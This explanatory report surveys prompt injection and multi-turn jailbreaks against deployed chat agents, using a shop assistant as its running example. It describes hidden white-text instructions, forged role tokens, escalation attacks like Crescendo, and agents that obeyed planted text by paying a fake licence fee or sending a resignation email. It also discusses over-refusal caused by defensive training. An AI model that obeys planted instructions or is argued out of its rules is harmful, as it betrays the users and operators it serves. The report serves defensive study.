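# Prompt injection and multi-turn jailbreaks against deployed chat agents, and the case for stronger models

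## Deployed chat agents and who can attack them

A chat agent is a language model that a company or person has set up to converse with people and, in many cases, to use tools such as email, a web browser or a payment system. Shops use chat agents to answer customers, and offices use them to sort mail. Most take messages from strangers, and many also read text that strangers wrote. Some of those strangers want the agent to pay out money, give away private data, or produce material that its makers trained it to refuse. Their attacks are called jailbreaking and prompt injection. Nobody has a complete solution to either, and the people who defend these systems disagree about how to protect them. Some favor more capable models that are harder to fool. Others would rather put restrictions around the model so that an attacker who fools it gains little.

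### The parts of an agent

Suppose a shop puts a support assistant on its website. The shop is the operator, the party that deploys the agent and writes its standing instructions. It rents the model from the company that developed it. The shop might instruct the assistant to be polite, discuss only the logged-in customer's orders, and refund only goods returned within thirty days. It also connects the assistant to two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds.

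When a customer asks where a parcel is, the shop's software assembles a prompt containing the standing instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far. The model reads the prompt and writes a request to look up the order. The software runs the lookup and appends the result to the prompt. The model then reads everything again and either answers the customer or requests another tool. Refunds work the same way. The model has no direct access to the shop's bank account, but it writes the refund request that the software carries out.

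A working prompt usually contains much more than this. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) lists web pages, emails, documents, product reviews and support tickets among the possible contents, all of which reach the model as one stream of tokens (word fragments). Prompt injection is possible because nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts the model should treat as instructions.

The customer can send text to the shop's assistant. A login identifies the account but reveals little about what the person using it wants, so the shop has no particular reason to trust the customer, who is therefore called an untrusted user. Other people can write to the assistant without opening the chat window. If the order lookup also returns the product page, they include everyone who has reviewed the product and the marketplace seller who wrote the listing. A courier can do it through a delivery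 note, and if the assistant opens attachments, so can whoever wrote them.

How much damage attackers can do depends on the agent's tools. A browser assistant that can only summarise is "low-risk", according to Mayur Sewani of the security vendor Forcepoint (*Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Infosecurity Magazine). Ariel Fogel works for another vendor, Pillar Security, and contributes to the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance. At a London trade conference, Fogel argued that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer and can now set off a chain of real actions (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). An attack on the shop's agent could therefore empty the refund account rather than just produce an embarrassing screenshot.

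### Three attacks

A jailbreak is an attempt by a user to make a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might ask the shop's support agent for help building a weapon and disguise the request so that the model will comply. This attack targets the model's trained refusals rather than the shop's own rules, such as its refund policy.

In a direct prompt injection, a user writes a message meant to override the operator's instructions. The user might want the assistant to reveal those instructions or grant a discount that the shop never offered. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content that the agent will read. For example, a seller could hide a line in a product listing that tells the assistant to disparage a competitor's goods, and a customer who asked for a fair comparison would never see it.

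| Attack | Who attacks | Whose rules break | Who is mainly harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | The user | The model developer's | People outside the conversation; the reputations of developer and operator |
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator's | The operator, and sometimes its other customers |
| Indirect prompt injection | A third party who wrote something the agent reads | The operator's, and the user's own request | The user, the operator or both |

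The last column matters most in practice. A jailbreaker gets what they asked for and won't complain, while the victim of an indirect injection has done nothing wrong and may never learn of the attack.

According to Rijo, the security company Preamble privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI in May 2022 under the name "command injection". That September, the data scientist Riley Goodside showed publicly that a model told to translate a text would abandon the task if the text contained a different instruction. A day later, the software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He modelled the name on SQL injection, an old attack on databases. In SQL injection, a programmer builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into it, and the visitor types something that the database executes as part of the command.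 Within days, Willison added a real example to his post. A recruitment start-up had released a Twitter bot that replied to any mention of remote work, and strangers got it to recite its own instructions and to threaten the president.

All of those attackers typed their prompts to the model themselves. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for attacks that plant instructions in material the model receives while someone else is using it. They showed that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar. They also classified the ways to deliver such text. An attacker can leave it where an agent will fetch it, send it by email, or trick users into pasting it in themselves, and can disguise it further by putting it inside an image.

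People still use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" loosely. Willison (2024) complained that others kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In his distinction, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* preserves, prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, while jailbreaking targets the model's own safety training. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a vendor's explainer, follows him and notes that OWASP's 2025 list of risks groups the two together. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* says its author once treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection but no longer does. Google's threat report of April 2026 describes direct injection as a user "jailbreaking" a chatbot, which merges two rows of the table above. Readers who see a success rate for "prompt injection" should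 therefore check which attack the testers ran.

### Three cases that strain the definitions

Suppose a customer asks a shop's assistant to refund a coat bought four months ago, and the assistant declines because the shop has a thirty-day limit. The customer then insists that the policy has changed, claims to be a manager running a test, and keeps pressing until the assistant pays. By the three tests, this is a direct prompt injection. Issuing refunds is the assistant's job, no developer trained the model to refuse them, and the shop both sets the limit and loses the money. Many people would call it a jailbreak because the user wears down a model's refusal by talking.

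Suppose instead that the shop refunds damaged goods at any time, and the customer falsely says that the coat arrived torn. The assistant then pays out while following its instructions perfectly. This is ordinary fraud, and it would work on a human clerk too. Fraud and attacks on the instructions can overlap, since a false claim to be a manager is both a lie and an attempt to override the rules. The distinction still matters for the remedy, because a model that never strayed from its instructions would refuse the customer in the earlier case but would still refund the torn coat.

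In the second case, an innocent customer copies an entire warranty letter from a marketplace seller into the chat and asks whether it covers her broken kettle. The letter contains a line in white type that tells the assistant to close her complaint. Because the text arrives in the user's own message, classifying attacks by channel would make this a direct injection. OWASP's definitions, as quoted in Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground*, tend to support that label, since a direct injection happens when the user's input alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways, and the user may do this inadvertently. Greshake and colleagues treat the same event as a "user-driven" form of the indirect attack. Their classification seems better because the author of the letter is the attacker and the customer is the victim.

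An experiment from November 2026 shows how easily this happens. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes giving two AI assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asking for worked answers. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge, but one version also contained a problem that was invisible to human readers and readable by text-extraction software. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document, and both solved the hidden problem anyway. The extra answer was harmless, and this was only one quiz, but the person who supplied the file had not asked for that work. For the shop, this means that even text in the customer's own message may not express what the customer wants.

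The third case is a public inbox. The shop lets its assistant answer mail sent to the support address, which anyone can write to. If a stranger writes in and tries to argue the assistant into a forbidden refund, the stranger is the user and the attack is direct. If the same assistant instead summarises the inbox each morning for an employee, the employee is the user, the stranger is a third party, and the identical email is an indirect injection. The type of attack depends on whom the agent is working for when it reads the email. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, notes that an indirect attack may need no input from the user, and Proofpoint describes calendar invitations that appear in the victim's calendar before anyone accepts them, where an assistant can summarise them.

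An attack through the inbox can also harm someone who isn't part of the exchange, such as another customer whose address the stranger persuades the assistant to send.

### What people have found on live websites

Evidence from outside the laboratory is mainly about indirect attacks, because anyone can crawl the public web for them, while a customer's argument with a chat agent over a refund stays in the shop's own logs.

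The most careful count is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), by academic and independent researchers. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for known injection phrases and added results from two services that scan internet-facing servers. After checking the matches by hand, they confirmed 15,387 planted instructions on 11,722 pages. In the crawl alone, fewer than one page in 100,000 carried one. The count is a lower bound because a search for known phrases misses new wording and most other languages, and a crawler can't reach pages behind a login.

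Most of the planters were not outside attackers. In the crawl, site operators themselves had written about 81% of the instructions. People posting things like job advertisements on somebody else's platform accounted for 18%, and commenters for under 2%. The aims were mostly crude or defensive:

| Aim (one instruction can have several) | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it output garbage | 8,894 |
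| Keep AI systems away from personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose a visitor as a bot | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Thirteen is a very small number, but Khodayari and colleagues found that customer-support agents were the main targets of the data-theft attempts and of another 157 instructions that tried to make the agent run destructive commands. Such agents are often connected to customer records and payment systems, so the shop's assistant belongs to the group that attackers rarely target but could harm most.

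The planted text seldom worked. The researchers put 100 distinct injections into web pages, presented the pages in four formats to 13 models, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of the 5,200 runs. Small models reading plain text complied most often, at 8%, while the closed commercial models complied in 0.6% of all their runs. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it. The results have two limitations. Some runs counted as resistance only because long raw pages exceeded what certain models could read, and the test covered only models writing summaries, with no tools that an injection could misuse.

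Google, which both builds and defends agents, scanned the same public archive and found a similar mix of pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI systems away, with little sophistication. It found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025 but gave no absolute count, so the rise may start from a very small base.

The remaining figures come from security vendors, who sell protection against these attacks and so have an interest in making the threat look large, though not all of their figures do. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026), from the vendor Signals Corps, examined the headers, which browsers never display, of 217 million web responses. Of the sites examined, 7,959 sent a header addressed to AI systems. Thirty of those sites were attempting an injection, and 22 of the 30 were pranks. In the company's tests, three Claude models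 ignored planted headers by default but obeyed them in 7 of 9 runs when the user's prompt told them to follow the site's directions.

Other vendors have found attacks intended to make money. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, documents a scam page for "military glasses" with hidden text meant to make an AI advertising reviewer approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such text fooling a deployed reviewer. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports on a fake documentation page, found by the vendor Zscaler, that told coding agents to buy a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler ran its own test agent against the page with 26 different models, and four of them paid. This result counts models rather than attempts, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.6% above. Still, it is weak evidence that an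 injection built around the agent's task works better than a prank telling it to output nonsense.

Confirmed victims remain few. In May, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), another vendor's report, put the number at a handful. By July, Proofpoint had found criminals advertising tools that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections, from about $150 a month. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted in November that Proofpoint had not established that exploitation was widespread. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little incentive to switch to prompt injection while deceiving people still works so well.

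## Why models obey text they should only read

### One stream of tokens

The shop's assistant writes its replies and tool requests by predicting one token at a time from the single stream that holds the shop's instructions and everyone else's text. The model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, point out that a token's embedding doesn't depend on who wrote it, so "refund" gets the same embedding in the shop's policy as in a stranger's product review. Later layers then combine information from all the tokens, including the stranger's, because otherwise the model couldn't answer a question about the review.

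Developers use special tokens to label where the operator's message, the user's message and a tool's output each start. If the software lets through a stranger's text that contains a copy of one of these tokens, the model receives the same input as it would from a genuine label. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites published attacks that forge labels in this way. It treats correct labelling as a security requirement, because models learn to give more weight to text under a privileged label. They learn this partly by accident, because the assistant in ordinary chat logs nearly always obeys the text that follows a system label, and a model trained on enough of these logs learns to do the same.

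Even correctly labeling a passage's role may not be enough, because the model has only learned what the label means. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) built probes that use a model's internal activity to detect which role it assigns to a passage. When injected text imitated a trusted role, the model treated it as having that role, whatever its label. The degree of confusion, measured before the model wrote anything, predicted whether an attack would succeed. On this account, a command hidden in a web page works because it sounds like something a user wrote.

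Pant and colleagues compared how Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, internally represents system prompts and user messages, to see whether it separates the two. The representations moved apart in the early-middle layers, then partly converged towards the output. It's hard to know how much of the gap reflects who wrote the text, since system prompts and user messages also differ in subject and style.

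### Why the database remedy does not carry over

SQL injection, which gave prompt injection its name, has a reliable cure called a parameterised query or prepared statement. Suppose the shop's website looks up orders in a database. The programmer writes the command with a gap for the order number. The database parses the command before it receives any text from the customer, then treats that text only as a value for the gap. If a customer types a database command into the box, the database searches for an order with that text as its number and finds none.

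The fix for SQL injection works because SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell code from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that natural language has no such grammar. For example, "This order still needs a refund" could be a complaint, a statement of fact or a request to act. Developers also train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

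In December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, a technical director at the centre. David C accepts that the two attacks look alike, but disagrees with experienced web developers who infer that a proper fix must exist and they only need to apply it. Inside a model, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'", and training the model or marking up the text only adds a distinction between instructions and data on top of a technology that doesn't have one.

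The article instead compares the model to a "confused deputy", security engineers' term for a program that an attacker tricks into using permissions the attacker lacks. A product reviewer can't issue refunds, but the shop's assistant can, so a reviewer might trick the assistant into issuing one. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He advises developers to reduce the likelihood of an attack and the harm it can do, and to drop the application if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. The article warns that prompt injection could follow the same course as SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, more than a decade after its discovery, because so many websites had been built without protection.

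Other security researchers still find the older comparison with SQL injection useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), whose authors work at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, cites prepared statements as a model of good design. The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because the paper also recommends restricting what the agent can do and doesn't assume the model will keep instructions and data apart. The comparison correctly explains why prompt injection happens but is misleading about how to fix it.

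An agent has to obey some of the text that its tools return, whereas a database never needs to execute a customer's order number as a command. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tool documentation, which must change an agent's behaviour for the agent to learn to use the tool. If the courier's tracking service asks for a postcode as well as an order number, the shop's assistant should supply the postcode, but it should not supply the customer's card number if the service asks for that. Both requests are instructions from the same third party, so a perfect separator of instructions from data would flag both without determining which one the assistant should follow.

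Christodorescu and colleagues liken this to a program that loads new code while it runs. Web browsers do that all the time, but a browser usually knows which address a script came from and can confine it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that an agent often has no good way to tell where an instruction came from, and that training can make its confinement likely but can't guarantee it.

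### Teaching a model whom to obey

Nothing in a model's architecture ranks some messages above others, so developers have tried to train models to do it. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) ranked the operator's system message first, the user's messages second and tool outputs last. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, now long out of date, on two kinds of example. In the first, they split a request, such as one for a twenty-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to write the poem. In the second, a lower-ranking message contained an instruction that conflicted with a higher-ranking one or was unrelated to it, and they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen that instruction. When asked to translate a text that contains a command, the trained model translates the command instead of following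 it.

Wallace and colleagues deliberately left jailbreaks out of the training data, but resistance to jailbreaks still rose. Refusals of harmless requests also rose on two test sets, one of innocent questions about the system message and one of permitted requests written in the style of known jailbreaks. This happened because a model can avoid every injection by never following a lower-ranking instruction, and that policy scores better when more of the training data consists of attacks. For tool output, the 2024 version treated every instruction found while browsing as one to ignore, which is too strict for the courier's postcode.

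OpenAI then put a ranking into its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Under the first version, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, models should by default treat instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. Because this is a default, a user can still ask the agent to follow the instructions in an email.

The training method has changed more. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, also at OpenAI, rank four sources: system (here OpenAI itself), developer (the operator), user and tool. They define obedience exactly. Start with the set B₀ of all possible replies. Going down the ranks, let Cᵢ be the replies that would satisfy source i. Then

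Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ if it is empty.

The shop's policy rules out every reply that refunds a coat after four months. If a customer asks for Spanish, only the Spanish replies among the rest remain. If a customer demands the late refund, no reply can satisfy both the policy and the demand, so the demand is dropped. The definition handles conflicts well, but it can miss indirect injection. If a customer asks what kettles the shop sells, and a seller's listing includes an instruction to mention one brand first, that instruction conflicts with nothing anyone has said, so the definition, read literally, allows it.

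Guo and colleagues trained their model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and the rewarded ones become more likely. Each task sets a simple rule, such as keeping a PIN secret or replying in a fixed format. A second model, without safety training, writes a lower-ranking message meant to break the rule, testing drafts on the current version of the model being trained and revising them until it reaches a set limit. A short program then checks the trained model's reply and gives the reward if the reply followed the rule. The team didn't use an AI judge because the model being trained might learn to fool it.

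They also expected the model to find shortcuts, such as refusing whenever a password comes up, so they added tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and a refusal counts as failure. Without these tasks, average robustness rose from 0.94 to 0.96, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 0.95 to 0.83, so a team that looked only at attack results would have chosen the worse model.

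Training on these artificial rules also helped the model in conversations too subtle for a program to grade, and against human attackers who could revise their attempts. Those attackers succeeded on 12% of tasks instead of 36%. The training also made the model do a little worse in comparisons of ordinary chat quality. When Guo and colleagues froze the trained model and let a new attacker learn against it, that attacker's success rate gradually climbed.

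Later work has mostly refined the examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extends the ranking to five levels and gives severe violations more weight. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two conflicting text-processing instructions and runs code for each to produce an exact good answer and an exact bad one.

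### Training against automated attackers

Most of those exercises are short. A browser agent may take a hundred steps through pages that strangers wrote, and developers train for that separately. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company does this for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model to plant injections that make the agent do real harm, such as sending an email or moving money. The attacker can test a draft injection in a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, and then revise it. Outsiders don't see the full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes to find attacks before they do. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent followed the planted email and sent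 the user's resignation to the chief executive.

OpenAI then retrains the agent on the attacks that still work, to teach it to ignore the planted text and carry on with the user's task. Anthropic's training has a similar aim. Its *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, published with the older model Claude Opus 4.5, describes placing injections in simulated web content and rewarding the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when they sound official or urgent.

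How far this generalises depends on which strategies the attacker comes up with. OpenAI's attacker found some that its human testers had missed, while Anthropic reported that human experts were still better than automated systems at inventing new ones. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) reported that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, using plausible lies that also work on people.

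That makes over-refusal harder to avoid. An agent loses nothing by learning to distrust a web page that tells it to forget its instructions. But if the attack is a polite note saying that finance has approved an invoice, rewarding refusal will also teach the agent some distrust of genuine notes from finance. This trade-off need not be fixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT‑6 Astra resisted both jailbreaks and injections much better than its predecessor, and that it handled harmful requests more safely while refusing fewer harmless ones. OpenAI credited new training techniques for the gain against jailbreaks but did not describe them in the overview.

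Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they reply or act. In principle, this lets a model check who wrote an instruction and whether the user would want it followed, even when the attack is new to it. The reward in *IH-Challenge* depends on the reply, so reasoning is rewarded only when it leads to a reply that keeps the rule. Guo and colleagues think their model became better at reasoning about conflicting instructions, but their main experiments varied the training, not the amount of reasoning, so the benefit of reasoning remains uncertain. Reasoning could also increase over-refusal, since a model rewarded for suspicion can usually find something suspicious. It is also part of the same text stream as the model's input, and Ye and colleagues found that models could mistake reasoning forged by an attacker for their own.

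### Is prevention impossible?

Many security experts think that no amount of such training will fully prevent prompt injection. The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the strongest claim in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (July 2026), writing that "preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case". A reader objected that the paper Schneier had linked was about jailbreaks and did not prove this. David C writes only that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and OpenAI writes that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The existing proofs in this area are all narrower than Schneier's claim.

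The oldest explanation concerns jailbreaks. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved writer, with weight α, and a well-behaved one, with weight 1 − α. Each sentence of the prompt is evidence about which of them is writing. If sentences typical of the bad writer raise the logarithm of its odds by more than β on average, about log(1/α)/β of them are enough to make the two writers equally likely. So if β is 1 and training makes the bad writer a thousand times rarer, the attacker needs at most about seven more sentences.

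The result depends on the two writers staying distinguishable however long the prompt grows. It also requires α to be above zero, so it doesn't apply to behaviour that training has removed altogether. It doesn't transfer easily to indirect injection, where the attacker may control only one product review in a long prompt that other people wrote.

To address prompt injection, Pant and colleagues require that a model's important decisions, such as whether to refuse or to call a tool, depend only on what untrusted text means, never on how it is encoded. They show that if trusted and untrusted text have overlapping internal representations, even the best possible classifier will sometimes mistake one for the other. Its error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far the two distributions differ, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. Because training covers only finitely many of the endless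 ways an attacker can reword a message, good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour on a new rewording.

That is a sound argument against a guarantee. The paper also calls perfect prevention "mathematically impossible", which doesn't follow, because a model can respond correctly to a rewording it wasn't trained on. In the paper's own small test, two open models refused all five injection techniques. The theorem also excludes designs that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or that leave permissions to software outside the model. Pant and colleagues mention an early system, ASIDE, that uses different embeddings for instructions and data, starting at the first layer. An attacker can't forge that difference, though the model presumably still has to learn how to use it.

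*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) contains a computer-checked proof about filters that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. If such a filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, it must also leave unchanged some prompts exactly on the boundary of safety. Under further conditions, some unsafe prompts remain unsafe after rewriting. Bhatt and colleagues state that the theorem does not apply to filters that block prompts instead of rewriting them, or to output filters, human review or better training.

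Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models, a prompt filter cannot work if it runs much faster than the model. The attacker hides the harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not. The proof relies on a standard kind of cryptographic assumption and on a model built for the purpose. Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model, whereas Pant and colleagues conclude that training the model can't be enough. These conclusions are compatible because a filter has to interpret a message to judge it, while a cap on refunds works without interpreting the message.

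No one has yet proved the broad claim that persistent attackers will always get past a model trained to separate instructions from data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, which argues for controls outside the model, calls it a conjecture. The claim rests on a long record of broken defences, which is good evidence about the past but weaker evidence about models that are still improving. Even if the conjecture is true, successful attacks could become very rare or very difficult. Even with a proof that some wording will fool its assistant, the shop wouldn't know how long an attacker would need to find that wording.

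## What an attacker gains from several turns

A multi-turn attack uses several messages, each of which can depend on the model's earlier replies. Because a chat agent answers each new message, an attacker can try different wordings within one conversation to find one that works. The format looks ordinary because honest customers also ask follow-up questions and argue with refusals.

Extra turns can help an attacker through context, feedback and repetition, and published success rates usually mix the three. Context helps because everything said so far stays in the prompt. If a customer wants a refund for a coat bought four months ago, a long, friendly exchange about the shop's high standards may make the late refund look like the natural next step. Feedback helps because an assistant that explains its refusal shows the customer what to argue next, which would be just as useful in a fresh chat.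 Repetition helps because models choose their words partly at random, so a request that fails once may succeed when the customer sends it again.

The shop would defend against each of these differently. Starting a new conversation wipes out the context but does nothing about repetition. A cap on attempts limits repetition, and a refusal that gives no reasons limits feedback, though it also annoys honest customers. How much each one helps the attacker also matters for testing. Testers could find nearly all of a model's weaknesses by sending single messages many times if most of the gain came from repetition, but they would miss a lot if most of it came from context.

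### How published attacks use the turns

The survey *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) counted 45 published methods up to August 2026. Many use one or more of three patterns. In gradual escalation, the attacker starts with an innocent related topic and moves towards the forbidden one in small steps. In reframing, the attacker keeps the goal but changes the justification after a refusal. In splitting, the attacker breaks a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, then combines the answers. Some attackers explore several conversations in parallel, or put each part in a separate conversation so that no single transcript contains the whole request.

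Crescendo is an escalation attack from Microsoft that later researchers often use as a point of comparison. In *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) describe sending messages that contain nothing openly harmful and build on the model's own replies. Working by hand, with at most four attempts per task, they got the main chatbots of the time to produce nearly every forbidden output they tried for.

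Their automated version used all three advantages. It built up context over as many as ten rounds, rephrased questions after refusals, and attempted each task in ten separate runs. Against GPT-4, 56% of runs succeeded on average, but 98% of the 50 tasks succeeded in at least one run. On Gemini Pro, Crescendo's average success rate per run was 40 percentage points higher than the next-best attack's, but its lead was only 8 points when one success in ten runs was enough. The lead had to shrink somewhat because success rates can't exceed 100%, but ten tries also made up for much of the weaker attack's disadvantage.

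People were better at jailbreaking models than the automated attacks of 2024. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, gave experienced testers up to 30 minutes each to extract 240 kinds of harmful output from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, protected by one of four defences. Against three of the defences, the testers' success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined. Against the fourth, the testers succeeded on 70% of requests, while its developers had reported 0% for automated attacks. About 92% of the successful attacks took more than one turn.

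This is good evidence that the defences were much weaker than their published scores suggested, but weaker evidence that attackers gain from using several turns. The comparison was between people and programs as well as between conversations and single messages, and up to three people could try each request. Nobody limited the testers to one message, so the 92% reflects how they chose to work and can't show that one message would have failed. Li, Han and colleagues also urge caution about the comparison, and suggest a single-message trial with human testers as future work.

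### Why a conversation might weaken a model

Russinovich and colleagues attribute Crescendo's effectiveness mainly to models' tendency to stay consistent. Language models continue patterns and give particular weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves, so a model that has complied with several small requests is more likely to comply with the next. The researchers compare this to the "foot-in-the-door" effect in psychology, where people who grant a small favour become more willing to grant a large one.

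They tested the idea on Llama 2 70B with a mild goal, a paragraph containing a swear word, and a conversation of three messages. They estimated the chance of success from how likely the reply was to open with a word of agreement rather than an apology. The final message had a 99.9% chance of success after both earlier exchanges, but only 17% without the first one. When the final message named the word instead of referring back to the model's reply, the chance fell below 1%, even with the same earlier exchanges.

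Another explanation fits that drop at least as well. No single message reveals what the user is after, so a filter that reads messages one at a time has nothing to flag. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues sort attacks by how much a defender must read before the intent shows, from one message to a whole conversation to several linked conversations. This explanation accounts well for why filters fail but less well for why the model does, since by the last turn the model has the entire conversation in its prompt and could in principle infer the intent.

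If developers do most of their safety training on short exchanges, a model may learn to recognise a harmful request that arrives all at once but miss the same request at the end of a conversation. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, tested this with a defence called circuit breakers, extra training on single exchanges that disrupts a model's internal activity when it starts to produce something harmful. The defence's developers had reported that unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time on average. Automated Crescendo attacks, which take several turns, succeeded 54% of the time against the protected model and 64% against the unprotected one. Crescendo also had retries that a single message doesn't get, but the protection clearly carried over poorly.

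Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a classifier to tell harmful replies from harmless ones by a model's internal activity. It was more than 99% accurate on single exchanges. They then took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and gave each reply to the model unchanged, preceded by varying amounts of its conversation. The more of the conversation they included, the fewer of the reply's tokens the classifier tended to mark as harmful.

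The researchers used the same setup to test directly whether the attack works because the model stays consistent with its earlier replies. They removed the markers that show which text the model wrote, so that the whole conversation arrived as one long message from the user. The classifier's results barely changed, and the attack generally still worked. When they instead hid the content of the model's earlier replies, the final reply looked more harmful in some conversations and about the same in others. So the earlier replies can matter, but apparently because of the text they add to the conversation, not because the model wrote them. This agrees with the finding by Ye and colleagues that a passage's label affects models less than how the passage sounds. However, the study tested only one attack on one 8-billion-parameter model, and the classifier may have picked up some difference other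 than harmfulness.

Later specialist training may widen the gap. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical ethics in Japanese, the median safety score across models fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Models specialised for medicine fell below 4. These results are consistent with specialist training weakening safety behaviour that was already weak in longer conversations, but the scores alone can't separate the effect of context from that of more pointed questions.

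### How much of the gain is repetition?

Even if these numbers are right, the conversation itself may add little. An attacker with ten messages gets ten chances, and ten single messages sent separately might have worked as well. To test this, researchers have to hold the number of chances fixed, and few published comparisons do so cleanly.

Some results suggest that attackers gain little from several turns. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), the same attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when written as one message and 24.1% when written as several. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained one AI agent to attack another, and its peak success rate on the hardest tasks was 73.1% with a single message and 77.4% with up to three. That agent had already learned from a great many attempts during training, so it may have had little left to learn during a conversation.

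Similar averages can hide differences, however. In the 2024 comparison, 41.7% of the successful attacks on Claude 3 Opus worked only when spread over several messages, and 8.3% worked only as a single message. On GPT-3.5 the pattern reversed, and no attack worked only when spread over several messages. *MultiBreak* (2026) found more failures in conversations than with single messages, even with only one attempt per request. But a separate tool wrote the single messages, so some of the difference may come from how well each set was written.

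Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made the most thorough attempt to hold the conditions constant, in *MT-JailBench*. They reran five published multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests. In one setting, each attack kept its original design and could exchange up to 50 messages with the target. In the other, every attack had at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, and could not start over. They also measured how often three different judges, the AI models that decide whether a reply counts as a success, agreed with each other. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded against GPT-5, a 2025 model.

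| Attack | Original budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Original budget, all three judges | Small budget, all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81% | 46% | 21% | 11% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71% | 65% | 12% | 8% |
| X-Teaming | 57% | 32% | 38% | 25% |
| ActorBreaker | 35% | 15% | 26% | 11% |
| Crescendo | 24% | 25% | 19% | 18% |

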